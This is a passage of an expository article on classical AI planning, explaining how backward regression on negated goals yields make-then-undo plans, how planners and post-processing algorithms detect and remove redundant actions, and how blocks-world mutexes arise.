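# Negated goals in classical planning, and plans that make a condition true in order to undo it

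## How a planner works backward from a goal that something be false

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. A program that does this, called a planner, takes a description of the current state of the world, a list of available actions, and a goal. It outputs a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the goal holds. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot named Shakey some autonomy. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, came out of the Stanford Research Institute in 1971, and researchers still describe actions in a simplified version of the STRIPS format. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), now the standard, extends that format.

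Many goals are positive, such as having the container at the dock, but a goal can also be for something to be false, such as the floor not being dirty or the house not being on fire. This is called a negated goal, "not p". The action that makes p false often works only when p is true. Putting out a fire, for example, requires a fire. So a planner that reasons backward from "no fire" reaches "fire" after one step, and a way of starting a fire after the next. The resulting plan is to light a fire and then put it out.

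A plan that makes a condition true in order to undo it looks like a bug. In some problems it is one, caused by a mistake by the person who wrote the model. In others, no sensible planner would return such a plan, and in still others it is the only plan that works. Seeing exactly how the plan comes about helps to tell these cases apart.

### Facts, states and actions

Classical planning, the basic form of automated planning, makes strong simplifying assumptions, which Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) list in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*. There are finitely many states and actions, and the world changes only when the agent acts. Each action has a single outcome, which the agent can predict with certainty. The agent always knows the current state, and time is represented only as a sequence of states and actions. In such a world, a fire can start only if an action in the plan starts it.

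A state is the set of facts true at one moment. For example, a small world might have three possible facts: fire, water (water is at hand) and matches (matches are at hand). Each fact is either in the set or not, so there are 2³ = 8 states, from the empty set to {fire, water, matches}. In the state {water, matches} there is no fire, because fire is not in the set. The convention that every unlisted fact is false is called the closed-world assumption.

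A state therefore never contains an entry such as "not fire". Rowe states this explicitly in *Instructions for use of the Metutor means-ends tutoring system*, the manual for a tutoring program whose main example puts the student in charge of a fire team on a US Navy ship. Negated facts never appear in the program's state descriptions, because leaving a fact out already denies it. They can appear among the conditions of an action, where they are satisfied if the fact is absent.

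An action has preconditions (what must hold before it), add effects (facts it makes true) and delete effects (facts it makes false). The tiny world has two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| extinguish | fire, water | nothing | fire |
| ignite | matches, not fire | fire | nothing |

Neither action uses anything up, so the water and the matches are still there afterward.

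An agent can apply an action in a state if all the action's preconditions hold there. The action first deletes facts from the state and then adds facts to it. For a state s and an action a, the next state is (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), where the minus sign removes facts from a set and ∪ joins two sets. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this order. Aiello and Georgievski add first and delete second, but the difference matters only for an action that adds and deletes the same fact, and neither fire action does. The extinguish action turns {fire, water} into {water}, and it can't be applied in {water, matches}.

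In PDDL the actions and the goal look like this (the goal sits in a separate problem file):

```
(:action extinguish
  :precondition (and (fire) (water))
  :effect (not (fire)))

(:action ignite
  :precondition (and (matches) (not (fire)))
  :effect (fire))

(:goal (not (fire)))
```

The expression `(not (fire))` occurs three times here, with a different meaning each time. As an effect of extinguish it deletes a fact, as a precondition of ignite it requires the fact to be absent when the action is applied, and as a goal it requires the fact to be absent when the plan ends. Basic STRIPS allows only the first use. PDDL allows all three, but a domain with negated preconditions has to declare them at the top to show what a planner must support.

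Rowe lists a burning fire among the logically necessary preconditions of extinguish, the ones that should stay, though a modeller could leave it out on the view that spraying water on a cold stove does no harm. Rowe otherwise favors few preconditions. A student who forgets to equip the fire team should be able to try anyway and see the team get burnt, which Rowe thinks is more educational than an extra precondition. However, the program's own listing does require the team to be equipped.

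An undoing action, as the term is used here, has p among its preconditions and deletes p. Such actions are common. In Rowe's tutor, the recommended action for getting rid of smoke requires smoke, and the one for getting rid of water requires the area to be watery. In Aiello and Georgievski's notes, unlocking a door requires the door to be locked. An enabling action makes p true, which makes the undoing action possible. For example, ignite is the enabling action for extinguish.

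### The regression rule

A planner can search forward from the initial state, trying actions until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal, or it can search backward from the goal. The philosopher John Pollock traces the backward method to Aristotle. In *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (1998), Pollock describes it as finding an action that would achieve the goal under certain circumstances, then making those circumstances a subgoal. The process repeats until it reaches subgoals that already hold. In Pollock's example, the goal is to light a fire. Lighting a match will achieve this if one has a match and tinder, so having both becomes the new subgoal.

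A planner that works backward from a goal can avoid considering most actions. Aiello and Georgievski imagine a user with ten keys who wants to be holding a particular one. A forward search may have to try all ten versions of "get key", whereas a backward search immediately matches the goal to the right one. Planners nonetheless search forward more often. Aiello and Georgievski say this is mainly because a subgoal in backward search stands for a set of states, and good heuristics (estimates of the remaining distance) are hard to design for such sets. The backward step is still used, however. Chen and colleagues list uses in plan monitoring, symbolic search and embodied AI, and their own planner, Moose, learns general rules by working backward through the solutions of training problems.

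That backward step, called regression, works out what must hold before an action so that a given goal holds after it. Regression is simple for positive goals. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the goal is that a cake be in the kitchen, and the last action is a robot putting the cake down there. The planner removes what the action achieves from the goal, which leaves nothing, and then adds what the action needs. The resulting subgoal is that the robot is in the kitchen and is holding the cake. A dog is also in the kitchen, but neither the goal nor the action depends on it, so regression doesn't involve it.

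For negated goals the bookkeeping has to cover falsity too. A literal is a fact or the negation of a fact. Let g be a set of literals, the goal. Let pre(a) be the preconditions of an action a, and let eff(a) be its effects written as literals, with each added fact as it stands and each deleted fact d as "not d". So eff(extinguish) is {not fire} and eff(ignite) is {fire}. The regression of g through a is then

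R(g, a) = (g − eff(a)) ∪ pre(a)

and it is defined only if

- a achieves at least one literal in g;
- no effect of a contradicts a literal in g;
- the resulting set does not contain a fact together with its negation.

Ghallab and colleagues give equivalent conditions in slightly different notation. *Regression Planning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, groups the conditions into two requirements. The action must be "useful", meaning that it achieves part of the goal, and "possible", meaning that it can come last without undoing any part of the goal.

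Ignoring some of these conditions does more harm than ignoring others. If a planner ignores usefulness and regresses through an action that achieves nothing in g, it loses only efficiency, as Suda (2013) points out in *Duality in STRIPS planning*. The new subgoal contains everything in the old one and perhaps more, so it is at least as hard to reach, but any resulting plan still works. Ignoring a contradiction between the effects and the goal is worse, because the "plan" may then end with an action that destroys something the goal requires. No state satisfies a subgoal that contains both a fact and its negation, so there is no point in searching further from it.

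If all the rule's conditions hold, then in every state that satisfies R(g, a), the agent can apply a, and the resulting state satisfies g. The planner can therefore replace g with the subgoal R(g, a).

### Regressing "not fire"

Start with the goal {not fire} and look for an action that could come last. Extinguish achieves "not fire", and it contradicts nothing in the goal. Applying the rule gives

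R({not fire}, extinguish) = ({not fire} − {not fire}) ∪ {fire, water} = {fire, water}

Replacing the goal "not fire" with a subgoal that includes "fire" doesn't violate the ban on contradictions, because the rule removes "not fire" before it adds the preconditions. The two literals are therefore never in the same set. They also describe different moments, since fire has to be true just before extinguish and false just after. Regressing "not p" through an action that needs p and deletes p always replaces "not p" with "p".

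In the everyday case, there is already a fire and water is available, so the initial state satisfies {fire, water}. The search ends there, and the plan is the single action extinguish.

But the regression rule applies to {fire, water} exactly as it applies to any other set of literals. Which action could come just before extinguish? No action adds water, so the water has to be there from the start. Extinguish itself is out, because it deletes fire. That leaves ignite, which adds fire and doesn't touch the water:

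R({fire, water}, ignite) = ({fire, water} − {fire}) ∪ {matches, not fire} = {water, matches, not fire}

Of the eight states, exactly one satisfies this subgoal, namely {water, matches}. It is easy to check the plan by running it forward from there:

| Step | State |
|---|---|
| Start | {water, matches} |
| After ignite | {fire, water, matches} |
| After extinguish | {water, matches} |

Every precondition holds when its action needs it, and there is no fire at the end, so this is a correct plan for the goal "not fire" under the rules of classical planning. It is a make-then-undo plan, which makes p true and later false again although the goal requires only that p be false.

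The problem is the intermediate subgoal {fire, water}, which requires the outcome that the goal was meant to exclude. The rule treats "fire" the same way as any other subgoal, such as "have a match" in Pollock's example. Regression keeps track of what has to hold before each action, but not why anyone wanted the fire out, because the goal never included that information.

The last subgoal contains the original goal, "not fire", plus two extra conditions. Two steps of backward reasoning have therefore led to a harder version of the same goal. Pruning tests in backward planners are meant to catch this kind of result.

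### Only the last state counts

This plan counts as correct because of how Ghallab and colleagues define a goal. A goal picks out the set of states that satisfy it, called goal states, and a plan is a solution if it leads from the initial state to one of them. Four of the eight states satisfy {not fire}. The only condition on the states in between is that each action must be applicable when its turn comes.

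Pollock spells out the same idea action by action. Leaving conjunctions aside, a literal is a result of a non-empty sequence of actions in one of two ways. Either the last action makes it true, under circumstances that the earlier actions bring about, or it already held before the last action and the last action doesn't reverse it. "Not fire" is a result of ignite followed by extinguish because extinguish makes it true under circumstances that ignite brings about. The definition still applies even though ignite also started the fire.

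In ordinary English, "no fire" can mean that there should be no fire when everything is finished, or that there should be no fire at any point. A homeowner who says it almost certainly means both. The goal {not fire} requires only that there be no fire at the end.

An example from the planning literature of the 1990s shows how general this limitation is. Suppose a robot should cook breakfast but never leave the house. In STRIPS there is no way to state that as a goal. The closest one can get is a goal with two facts, that breakfast is cooked and that the robot is in the house. A robot that goes out for eggs, comes back and cooks them satisfies it perfectly. "Never leave" is a condition on the whole course of events, while a STRIPS goal is a condition on the final state. (PDDL has since acquired ways to constrain every state along the way.)

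The goal {not fire} allows a fire in the middle of the plan, just as the goal "in the house" allows a trip to the shop.

The derivation above shows that ignite followed by extinguish is a candidate plan, but not that the search would ever reach it. It therefore doesn't show that a planner with this goal and a box of matches would start a fire. The derivation used no particular initial state until the very end, which is typical of the method. As *Regression Planning* notes, the backward search space is the same wherever the agent starts, and the search uses the initial state only to decide when to stop and for heuristics. The plan can start only from {water, matches}, a state in which there is already no fire.

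## Coffee delivery: why a fully informed planner never needs the detour

Lighting a fire and then putting it out is a correct plan for "not fire", but only in a state where there is already no fire. More generally, if a goal is a single negated fact, the planner knows the initial state and the goal is reachable, then some plan reaches it without first making the fact true. The example of a coffee delivery robot shows why, and how planners can still return such detours.

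### The textbook robot

*Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, from the same textbook by Poole and Mackworth as *Regression Planning*, describes a robot that carries mail and coffee between four locations, of which only the shop, the office and the lab matter here. "Coffee" means that the robot has coffee, and "wants" that a man named Sam wants some. The robot is always in exactly one place, so a subgoal that puts it in two places is as contradictory as one that contains a fact and its negation.

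| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pick up | shop, not coffee | coffee |
| move (shop to office) | shop | office |
| deliver | office, coffee | not coffee, not wants |

The robot can also move from the office back to the shop, and between the office and the lab.

In *Regression Planning*, the goal is that Sam not want coffee. If he doesn't want any at the start, the planner stops immediately. Otherwise it looks for an action that achieves "not wants", and the only one is deliver, which gives the subgoal {office, coffee}. Pick up can't be the last step before this subgoal because it leaves the robot in the shop, so the robot must have arrived at the office with the coffee. If it came from the shop, the planner works back to {shop, coffee} and then, through pick up, to {shop, not coffee}.

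None of these subgoals involves whether Sam wants coffee. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* points out that in the textbook's model, the robot can deliver coffee whether or not Sam wants it, and he doesn't want any afterward. So deliver is not an undoing action, and working backward from "not wants" never leads to "wants".

Two changes to the textbook example introduce the detour. First, deliver also requires that Sam want coffee, perhaps because he sends away coffee he didn't ask for. Second, a new action, tempt, requires that Sam not want coffee and makes him want it. Deliver is now an undoing action, and tempt is its enabling action.

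One line of backward search in the changed model goes like this:

| Action just regressed through | Resulting subgoal |
|---|---|
| none (the goal itself) | not wants |
| deliver | office, coffee, wants |
| move (shop to office) | shop, coffee, wants |
| pick up | shop, not coffee, wants |
| tempt | shop, not coffee, not wants |

Suppose the robot starts in the shop without coffee and Sam wants some. The initial state satisfies the fourth subgoal, and the plan is, as desired, to pick up the coffee, move, and deliver it.

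Now suppose that Sam doesn't want coffee. The initial state satisfies the first entry, so the right plan is to do nothing. But it also satisfies the last entry, so a planner that skipped the first would return a four-step plan in which the robot tempts Sam, fetches coffee and delivers it to achieve a goal that already held.

### Why a valid plan can always be cut

The do-nothing plan is a special case of a general shortcut. Any valid plan a₁, …, aₙ for the goal "not p" passes through states s₀, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the initial state. Since the plan is valid, p is false in sₙ, so the sequence has a first state sₖ in which p is false.

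Dropping every action after aₖ leaves a valid plan, because the remaining actions run as before and end in sₖ, where the goal holds. By the choice of k, p is true in every state before sₖ, so no action in the shortened plan turns p from false to true. An action might still add p while p is true, but that doesn't change p. If p is false at the start, then k = 0 and the shortened plan is empty.

The argument depends on every assumption in the setup. The goal must be "not p" alone, and only the final state can count. The initial state must also be known and the actions predictable, because otherwise nobody could tell which state is sₖ, and so where to cut the plan.

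Shortening a plan never raises its cost, as long as no action has a negative cost. If every action has a positive cost, the shorter plan costs strictly less, so a planner that guarantees a lowest-cost plan will never return a make-then-undo plan for a lone negated goal. But if tempting, fetching and delivering all have zero cost, the four-step plan ties with the empty one, and an optimal planner may return either.

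Forward search also avoids the detour with almost no extra work. A standard forward planner tests each state against the goal before expanding it, so it can't return a plan that passes through a goal state and continues. For a single negated goal, the detour is therefore mainly a problem in backward search.

### Three checks in a backward planner

The simplest safeguard is to test the goal against the initial state before doing anything else, and then to test each new subgoal in the same way. If Sam doesn't want coffee, the search ends before it begins. If he does want coffee, however, this test isn't always enough. A backward planner that follows one line of search as deep as it goes, instead of trying short plans first, can return this:

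pick up, move to office, deliver, move to shop, pick up, move to office, tempt, deliver

The robot brings Sam his coffee, goes back for another, talks him into wanting it and delivers that one as well. Each action's preconditions hold when the robot performs it. The initial-state test never stops the search early, because Sam wants coffee at the start and none of the subgoals matches the initial state. By the proof above, the plan can be cut after the first delivery, but a planner working backward from the second delivery hasn't reached the first one yet.

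Some backward planners also reject a new subgoal if it includes everything in the one immediately before it. This catches an action that makes no progress by itself, but it misses a loop of two steps. Regressing through deliver and then tempt gives

{not wants} → {office, coffee, wants} → {office, coffee, not wants}

Neighboring subgoals always disagree about "wants", so neither can include the other. The repetition shows up only between the first set and the third.

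*Regression Planning* has a stronger rule, which lets the planner discard any subgoal that is a superset of an earlier subgoal on the same path. The planner discards the third set because it contains "not wants", the only condition in the first set. This is safe because any state that satisfies the larger set already satisfies the smaller one, so the actions between them are unnecessary. In effect, the rule applies the truncation argument backward. It also blocks the eight-step plan, whose last two actions are tempt and deliver.

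The stronger rule depends on a detail of the model, though. Suppose tempt has no preconditions, so that the robot can tempt Sam even when he already wants coffee. Regressing through deliver and tempt now gives

{not wants} → {office, coffee, wants} → {office, coffee}

Tempting Sam isn't useful in any state that satisfies the last set. If he already wants coffee, tempt is unnecessary, and if he doesn't, the whole plan is unnecessary. Comparing the sets doesn't reveal this, because it doesn't consider the two cases separately. The last set doesn't contain "not wants", so it isn't a superset of the first, and it is smaller than the second, which looks like progress.

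| Check | If tempt requires "not wants" | If tempt has no preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal against the initial state | stops the loop only if Sam doesn't want coffee at the start | same |
| New subgoal against the previous one | misses the loop | misses the loop |
| New subgoal against all earlier ones | catches the loop | misses the loop |

Only the first of the three checks can stop the loop under both versions of tempt.

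### A second goal brings the detour back

The truncation proof extends to any goal, in the sense that one can always cut a plan at the first state where the whole goal holds. If the only goal is "not p", that is the first state where p is false. When there are other goals as well, the cut may come much later, and p can become true and then false again before that point.

Suppose the robot is in the office with coffee, Sam doesn't want any, and the goal is {not wants, lab}. Moving to the lab is enough. But this plan is also valid:

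| Step | State |
|---|---|
| Start | {office, coffee} |
| After tempt | {office, coffee, wants} |
| After deliver | {office} |
| After move to lab | {lab} |

Stopping at the first state that satisfies the whole goal doesn't shorten the plan, because that state is the last one. An optimal planner would return the single move if tempt and deliver have positive costs, but many planners are satisficing, meaning they accept any valid plan they can find quickly. A forward planner that tries tempt first can return all three steps. Discarding states the search has already visited doesn't prevent this, because the robot no longer has the coffee after deliver, which makes that state new.

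Nor can one repair the plan by deleting a single action. Without tempt, the robot can't deliver, because Sam doesn't want coffee. Without deliver, the plan ends with Sam wanting coffee, which violates the goal. Without the move, the robot never gets to the lab. Only deleting tempt and deliver together leaves a valid plan. Each half of the pair is there because of the other half. (If the goal also required the robot to get rid of its coffee, and delivery were the only way, the pair would have to stay.)

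### What it means for an action to be justified

Researchers have studied needless actions in their own right since the early 1990s. In *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, which restates their 1992 paper, Fink and Yang sort plans by how thoroughly useless steps have been ruled out.

The weakest standard is backward justification. An action is backward justified if it is the last to make a condition true before that condition is used by the goal or by another backward-justified action, even if the condition was already true. Fink and Yang give the example of pouring hot water into a cup and then microwaving it. The microwave step is backward justified because it is the last to make the water hot, even though the water was already hot.

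A plan is well-justified if no single action can go, which rules out the microwave. A plan is perfectly justified if no group of actions can go, however large or scattered. The difference between these two is exactly the difference between deleting tempt or deliver and deleting both. Fink and Yang illustrate it with a plan for boiling water:

1. Pour some water into a cup.
2. Tip the water out.
3. Pour in fresh water.
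4. Heat the cup in a microwave.

One can't skip only step 2, because a full cup can't be filled, or only step 3, because the cup has to be full at the end, but one can skip both. Steps 2 and 3 are themselves a make-then-undo plan, with "the cup is empty" as p. Emptying the cup is the enabling action, and refilling it is the undoing action.

Finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is hard because it requires considering arbitrary groups of actions, and a plan with 100 actions has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. Fink and Yang report that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of planning questions for testing language models, covers the removal of one action or two consecutive actions, which a program can check in polynomial time. Even testing every pair in a 100-action plan, consecutive or not, takes only 4,950 trials. An isolated make-then-undo pair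 is therefore easy to find. The difficulty arises when other actions in the plan exist only to support the pair.

Fink and Yang's practical compromise, greedy justification, takes that support partly into account. One removes an action, then removes every later action that no longer works without it, and checks whether the goal still holds at the end. The robot's plan does as follows:

| Standard | What it rules out | tempt, deliver, move to lab |
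|---|---|---|
| Backward justification | actions that supply nothing to the goal, directly or indirectly | passes |
| Well-justification | any single action that can go | passes |
| Greedy justification | an action that can go along with the later ones that fail without it | fails |
| Perfect justification | any group of actions that can go | fails |

### Action Elimination

Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, turned the greedy idea into a short program for cleaning up finished plans. According to Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani (2014), in *On Different Strategies for Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans*, they had reinvented an algorithm that Fink and Yang published in 1992. It takes the actions in order and treats each one like this:

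1. Mark the action and simulate the rest of the plan without it.
2. Whenever a later action can't run, mark that one too and carry on.
3. If the goal holds at the end, delete all the marked actions. Otherwise unmark them and keep the original action.

The algorithm first marks tempt in the robot's plan. Without tempt, Sam doesn't want coffee, so deliver can't run and the algorithm marks it too. The move to the lab can still run, and the final state satisfies the goal, so the algorithm removes both marked actions and leaves only the move. For a plan of n actions with at most p preconditions each, the running time grows no faster than n² × p.

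The algorithm can leave something behind, however. Let the robot start in the shop without coffee, with the same goal, and give the algorithm this plan:

pick up, move to office, tempt, deliver, move to lab

The algorithm first tries removing *pick up*. Without that action, the robot still tempts Sam but can't deliver the coffee, so Sam ends up wanting coffee and *pick up* has to stay. Later the algorithm reaches *tempt* and deletes it together with *deliver*. The robot now has no reason to pick up coffee, but the algorithm doesn't go back to check earlier actions. In the resulting plan, the robot needlessly carries a cup of coffee to the lab. A second pass would remove *pick up*.

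A more serious problem is that deleting the first unnecessary group of actions may rule out a better deletion. Balyo and colleagues describe an agent on a ring of locations that has to get from the first to the last, which are neighbors. In the plan, the agent goes straight there, comes back, and then walks all the way around. With ten locations, that makes 11 moves. Action Elimination works from the start of the plan, so it deletes the first two moves and leaves nine, all of which are needed. Deleting the last ten moves instead would have left a plan with only one move.

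Deleting both actions in a make-then-undo pair is not always the best repair, though the out-and-back pair here does look like the obvious thing to delete. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives an example with three facts, all false at the start and all wanted at the end. The first action makes two of them true, and the second makes both false again. Three more actions then make the three facts true one at a time. Deleting the first two actions leaves a plan of three actions. The best repair in this case is to delete only the second action, because two of the later actions then become unnecessary and can also be removed, which leaves a plan of two.

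Balyo and colleagues reduce the problem with a version called Greedy Action Elimination. It compares all the candidate groups, deletes the one with the highest cost, and repeats until none remain. It finds the best answer on the ring and in the three-fact example, and it removes the robot's leftover cup of coffee, but it can't guarantee the lowest-cost result in general. To get that guarantee, they translate the problem into logical formulas for a solver, with one variable per action that represents whether to keep it.

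Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2023), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning*, instead use a planner to remove the redundant actions. They build a new planning task in which each action of the old plan can only be applied or skipped, in the original order, and skipping has zero cost. An optimal solution is the lowest-cost valid plan obtainable by deleting actions alone. To ensure that redundant zero-cost actions are also removed, they raise the cost of each zero-cost action in the old plan to 1 and scale up the other costs, so that removing any action with a positive original cost lowers the total cost more than removing all the zero-cost ones.

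They also save work by first identifying some actions that every valid shortened plan must contain. For example, if only one action in the plan achieves part of the goal, that action has to stay. The robot's move to the lab is one of these actions, but Deliver isn't, because "not wants" is already true in the initial state.

### How much of this there is in real plans

The examples so far are small enough that anyone would spot the wasted steps. Planners also produce plenty of wasted steps on standard benchmark problems, though the number varies greatly with the planner and the domain.

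Nakhost and Müller ran Action Elimination on plans for four domains from the 2004 International Planning Competition. They scored each plan by dividing the cost of the best plan found in the experiments by that plan's cost, so higher is better. The total score for plans from ARVAND, a satisficing planner, rose 36%, from 81.07 to 110.25, with no new planning. The total for FF, another satisficing planner, barely rose, from 111.55 to 113.1. Much of ARVAND's gain came from the Satellite domain, where its score more than tripled.

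Balyo and colleagues took plans from three planners on domains from the 2011 competition. They gave each planner up to 10 minutes per problem and set it to find a plan as fast as possible, regardless of quality. Their exact method then removed the most expensive set of redundant actions from each plan. They also tested a simpler method that removes only inverse pairs, in which the second action reverses the effects of the first. Summed over the domains, their figures come to this:

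| Planner | Total plan cost | Redundant cost | Redundant share | Inverse-pair removal, as a share of redundant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric FF | 59,185 | 6,095 | 10% | 93% |
| Fast Downward | 116,698 | 7,654 | 7% | 75% |
| Madagascar | 150,266 | 37,759 | 25% | 31% |

Elevators and transport, two domains with high-cost actions, make up about nine tenths of the cost for each planner, so these totals mostly describe those two domains. No plan in the nomystery or pegsol domains had redundant actions.

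The last column is the closest available measure of make-then-undo behavior, but only a rough one. An inverse pair returns the world to its exact previous state. Ignite followed by extinguish does that, but tempt followed by deliver doesn't, because the coffee is gone. Conversely, driving a truck somewhere and back is an inverse pair even if there was no goal about where the truck should not be. Balyo and colleagues call inverse pairs the most common type of redundant action, which fits Metric FF's plans much better than Madagascar's.

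The two actions don't have to be adjacent to be removed. *Optimizing Plans through Analysis of Action Dependencies and Independencies* (Chrpa, McCluskey and Osborne, 2012) shows that both can be removed if no action between them depends directly on the first or deletes something that the second restores. The program described in the paper repeats the search, since removing one pair may make an enclosing pair removable. It also replaces some pairs with a single action. On plans from LPG, a fast planner that uses local search, it cut the length by 4–5% in two domains, more than 16% in a third and about 63% in a fourth, where plans for the harder problems shrank the most. The method misses some obvious cases. If a hoist builds a tower of crates, moves another crate and then takes part of the tower down, the middle move depends on the hoist being free, so the program keeps the tower-building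 actions.

Salerno and colleagues made the largest measurements more recently, examining 700 plans in 17 domains from the 2014 and 2018 competitions. Deletion lowered the cost of 283 of the plans (40%), by an average of 5.4%. It lowered no plan's cost in five of the domains, but in Barman it lowered the cost of 47 of the 57 plans.

The 2025 article breaks the same plans down by planner and counts actions instead of cost. Salerno and colleagues found that about 4% of the actions were redundant in plans from LAMA and BFWS, two strong satisficing planners, compared with 12% for Madagascar and 22.75% for YAHSP3. Rates in some domains were far higher. In YAHSP3's five plans for the Hiking domain, 55% of the actions were redundant. BFWS had 40% in its six plans for Termes, but none in several other domains. All of these planners were used to find a single plan as fast as possible, so the figures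 are weak evidence about planners that take more time.

None of these studies counted how often a planner made the fact in a negated goal true and then removed it. The redundancy figures cover every kind of needless action, so at most they give an upper limit on how often this happened needlessly in the same plans.

Removing unnecessary actions from a finished plan is usually quick. Action Elimination took less than a second on average in Nakhost and Müller's experiments, and it reduced plan cost as much as the exact method in 18 of the 26 combinations of planner and domain that Balyo and colleagues tested. Greedy Action Elimination matched the exact method in 21. The exact method was usually fast too, even though the problem it solves is NP-hard. It took longest on a set of 17 Fast Downward plans for the puzzle game Sokoban, about 250 seconds in total.

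Actions that a plan needed can also become needless when the goals change. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) studies what to do when a budget cut means that an approved plan can no longer achieve all its goals. In space operations, for example, operators may prefer skipping some tasks to sending up a new, unverified command sequence. The method may only delete actions, and it looks for the most valuable set of goals that the remaining actions can still achieve within the budget. Suppose the robot tempted Sam only because it had to get rid of its coffee, and that goal is dropped. The tempt and deliver actions then serve no purpose, and the robot can go straight to the lab.

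## The empty hand in the blocks world: a negation hidden in a positive fact

The blocks world, a standard test domain in planning, has a table, some blocks and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. Its usual description contains no negated goals or preconditions, but one of its facts, "hand empty", is true exactly when the hand isn't holding anything. With ten blocks, that positive fact stands for ten negations: not holding A, not holding B, and so on. Basic STRIPS has no negated preconditions, so an action that needs a free hand must list "hand empty" as a precondition instead.

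Course files from UMBC, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, define four actions, shown here for blocks A and B:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(A) | A on table, A clear, hand empty | holding A | A on table, A clear, hand empty |
| put-down(A) | holding A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | holding A |
| stack(A, B) | holding A, B clear | A on B, A clear, hand empty | holding A, B clear |
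| unstack(A, B) | A on B, A clear, hand empty | holding A, B clear | A on B, A clear, hand empty |

Only put-down and stack add "hand empty", and both require the hand to hold a block. They undo "holding A", and the enabling actions, pick-up and unstack, make it true. So the make-then-undo pattern can appear even when no goal is negated.

### Picking up a block to put it down

Take the goal {hand empty} and regress it through put-down(A), then through pick-up(A):

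R({hand empty}, put-down(A)) = {holding A}

R({holding A}, pick-up(A)) = {A on table, A clear, hand empty}

The last subgoal is the original goal plus two extra conditions, as in the fire example. Using unstack(A, B) instead of pick-up(A) gives {A on B, A clear, hand empty}, which also contains the goal. Any action that fills the hand needs it to be empty first, so the subgoal before such an action always contains the original goal. A planner that discards supersets of earlier subgoals stops here.

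### When the hand has to fill and empty again

Now suppose A is on B, the hand is empty, and the goal is {hand empty, B clear}. Unstacking A clears B, but it can't be the last action, because it deletes "hand empty". Something has to empty the hand afterward:

R({hand empty, B clear}, put-down(A)) = {holding A, B clear}

R({holding A, B clear}, unstack(A, B)) = {A on B, A clear, hand empty}

The initial state satisfies the last subgoal, and the plan runs like this:

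| Step | State |
|---|---|
| Start | {A on B, B on table, A clear, hand empty} |
| After unstack(A, B) | {holding A, B on table, B clear} |
| After put-down(A) | {A on table, B on table, A clear, B clear, hand empty} |

This plan also makes "holding A" true and then false, but here no solution can avoid it, because B stays covered until the hand lifts A. A planner that never picked up a block when the goal requires an empty hand couldn't solve the problem. The superset rule doesn't rule out this plan, since the last subgoal doesn't include "B clear".

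A less drastic shortcut, in which a backward planner works only on subgoals that are false in the initial state, also fails. Here the only such subgoal is "B clear". Unstack(A, B) can't come last because it leaves the hand holding A. The other actions that clear B are putting B down and stacking it on A, and both require the hand to hold B. The hand can pick up B only if B is already clear, so the search is circular. The planner has to work on "hand empty", even though it is true in the initial state.

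SWI-Prolog's *A Regression Planner for Actions in STRIPS Notation* is a small planner that, according to Spencer (2000), comes from *Computational Intelligence*, a 1998 textbook by Poole, Mackworth and Goebel. It first tries actions for subgoals that don't hold initially. A separate rule then covers facts that may be worth achieving even if they were true at the start. According to a comment in the code, "handempty" is the only such fact in the domain.

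As printed, however, the rule mistakenly calls `achieves(S,A)`, with the fact before the action, while the rest of the program uses `achieves(A,S)`, so the rule won't find any actions. The planner can still solve the problem because one of its general rules accepts an action for any subgoal, including one that held initially, though the planner tries such subgoals later. The simpler version, SWI-Prolog's *A Simple Regression Planner for Actions in STRIPS Notation*, doesn't check whether a subgoal held initially before choosing an action for it, so it needs no exception for the hand. It also has no loop check, so only its step limit keeps it from picking blocks up and putting them down indefinitely.

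### Two blocks in one hand

The subgoal {holding A, B clear} came up halfway through the derivation above. Unstack(A, B) was the right way to continue, but put-down(B) also makes B clear:

R({holding A, B clear}, put-down(B)) = {holding A, holding B}

The hand can hold only one block, so no plan can reach this subgoal, but regression still accepts it. *Progression and Regression Search* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) requires only that the last action delete none of the subgoals, and put-down(B) deletes only "holding B", which isn't one of them. The check for a fact and its own negation doesn't rule it out either, because both facts in the result are positive.

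The result is correct in a sense, because if the hand did hold both blocks, putting B down would leave it holding A, with B clear. Regression works on one action at a time, whereas the fact that the hand can hold only one block follows from the initial state and all the actions together. With two blocks there are nine possible facts and 2⁹ = 512 sets of facts. Only five of these sets are states that can occur: both blocks on the table, A on B, B on A, A in the hand, and B in the hand.

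Impossible subgoals, which researchers call spurious, can't lead to a wrong plan, because the initial state never satisfies them or anything regressed from them. But they can waste a lot of time. With three blocks and the goal {A on B, B on C, hand empty}, nine of the 18 actions add "hand empty", and regression accepts all nine as the last step. Only stack(A, B) produces a possible subgoal. In the other eight subgoals, the hand is holding a block that is still part of the tower.

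One remedy is to list impossible combinations by hand. The textbook Prolog planner does this for a delivery robot: an object can't be in two places, can't sit somewhere while someone carries it, and can't be held by two carriers. In the blocks world, the list would include the hand holding two blocks, and the hand holding a block while being empty. Storing a condition and its opposite as one two-valued variable rules out some of these combinations automatically. A handwritten list works only if the modeller thinks of every combination, so planners usually compute the list instead.

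### How a planner finds mutexes

A mutex is a pair of facts that cannot both be true in any reachable state. *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Spurious Transitions on Abstraction-based Heuristics* (Sadeqi, Holte and Zilles, 2017) traces mutex detection in planning to Graphplan, a planner from 1995. Bonet and Geffner adapted the idea for their backward planner, HSPr, in *Planning as heuristic search* (2001).

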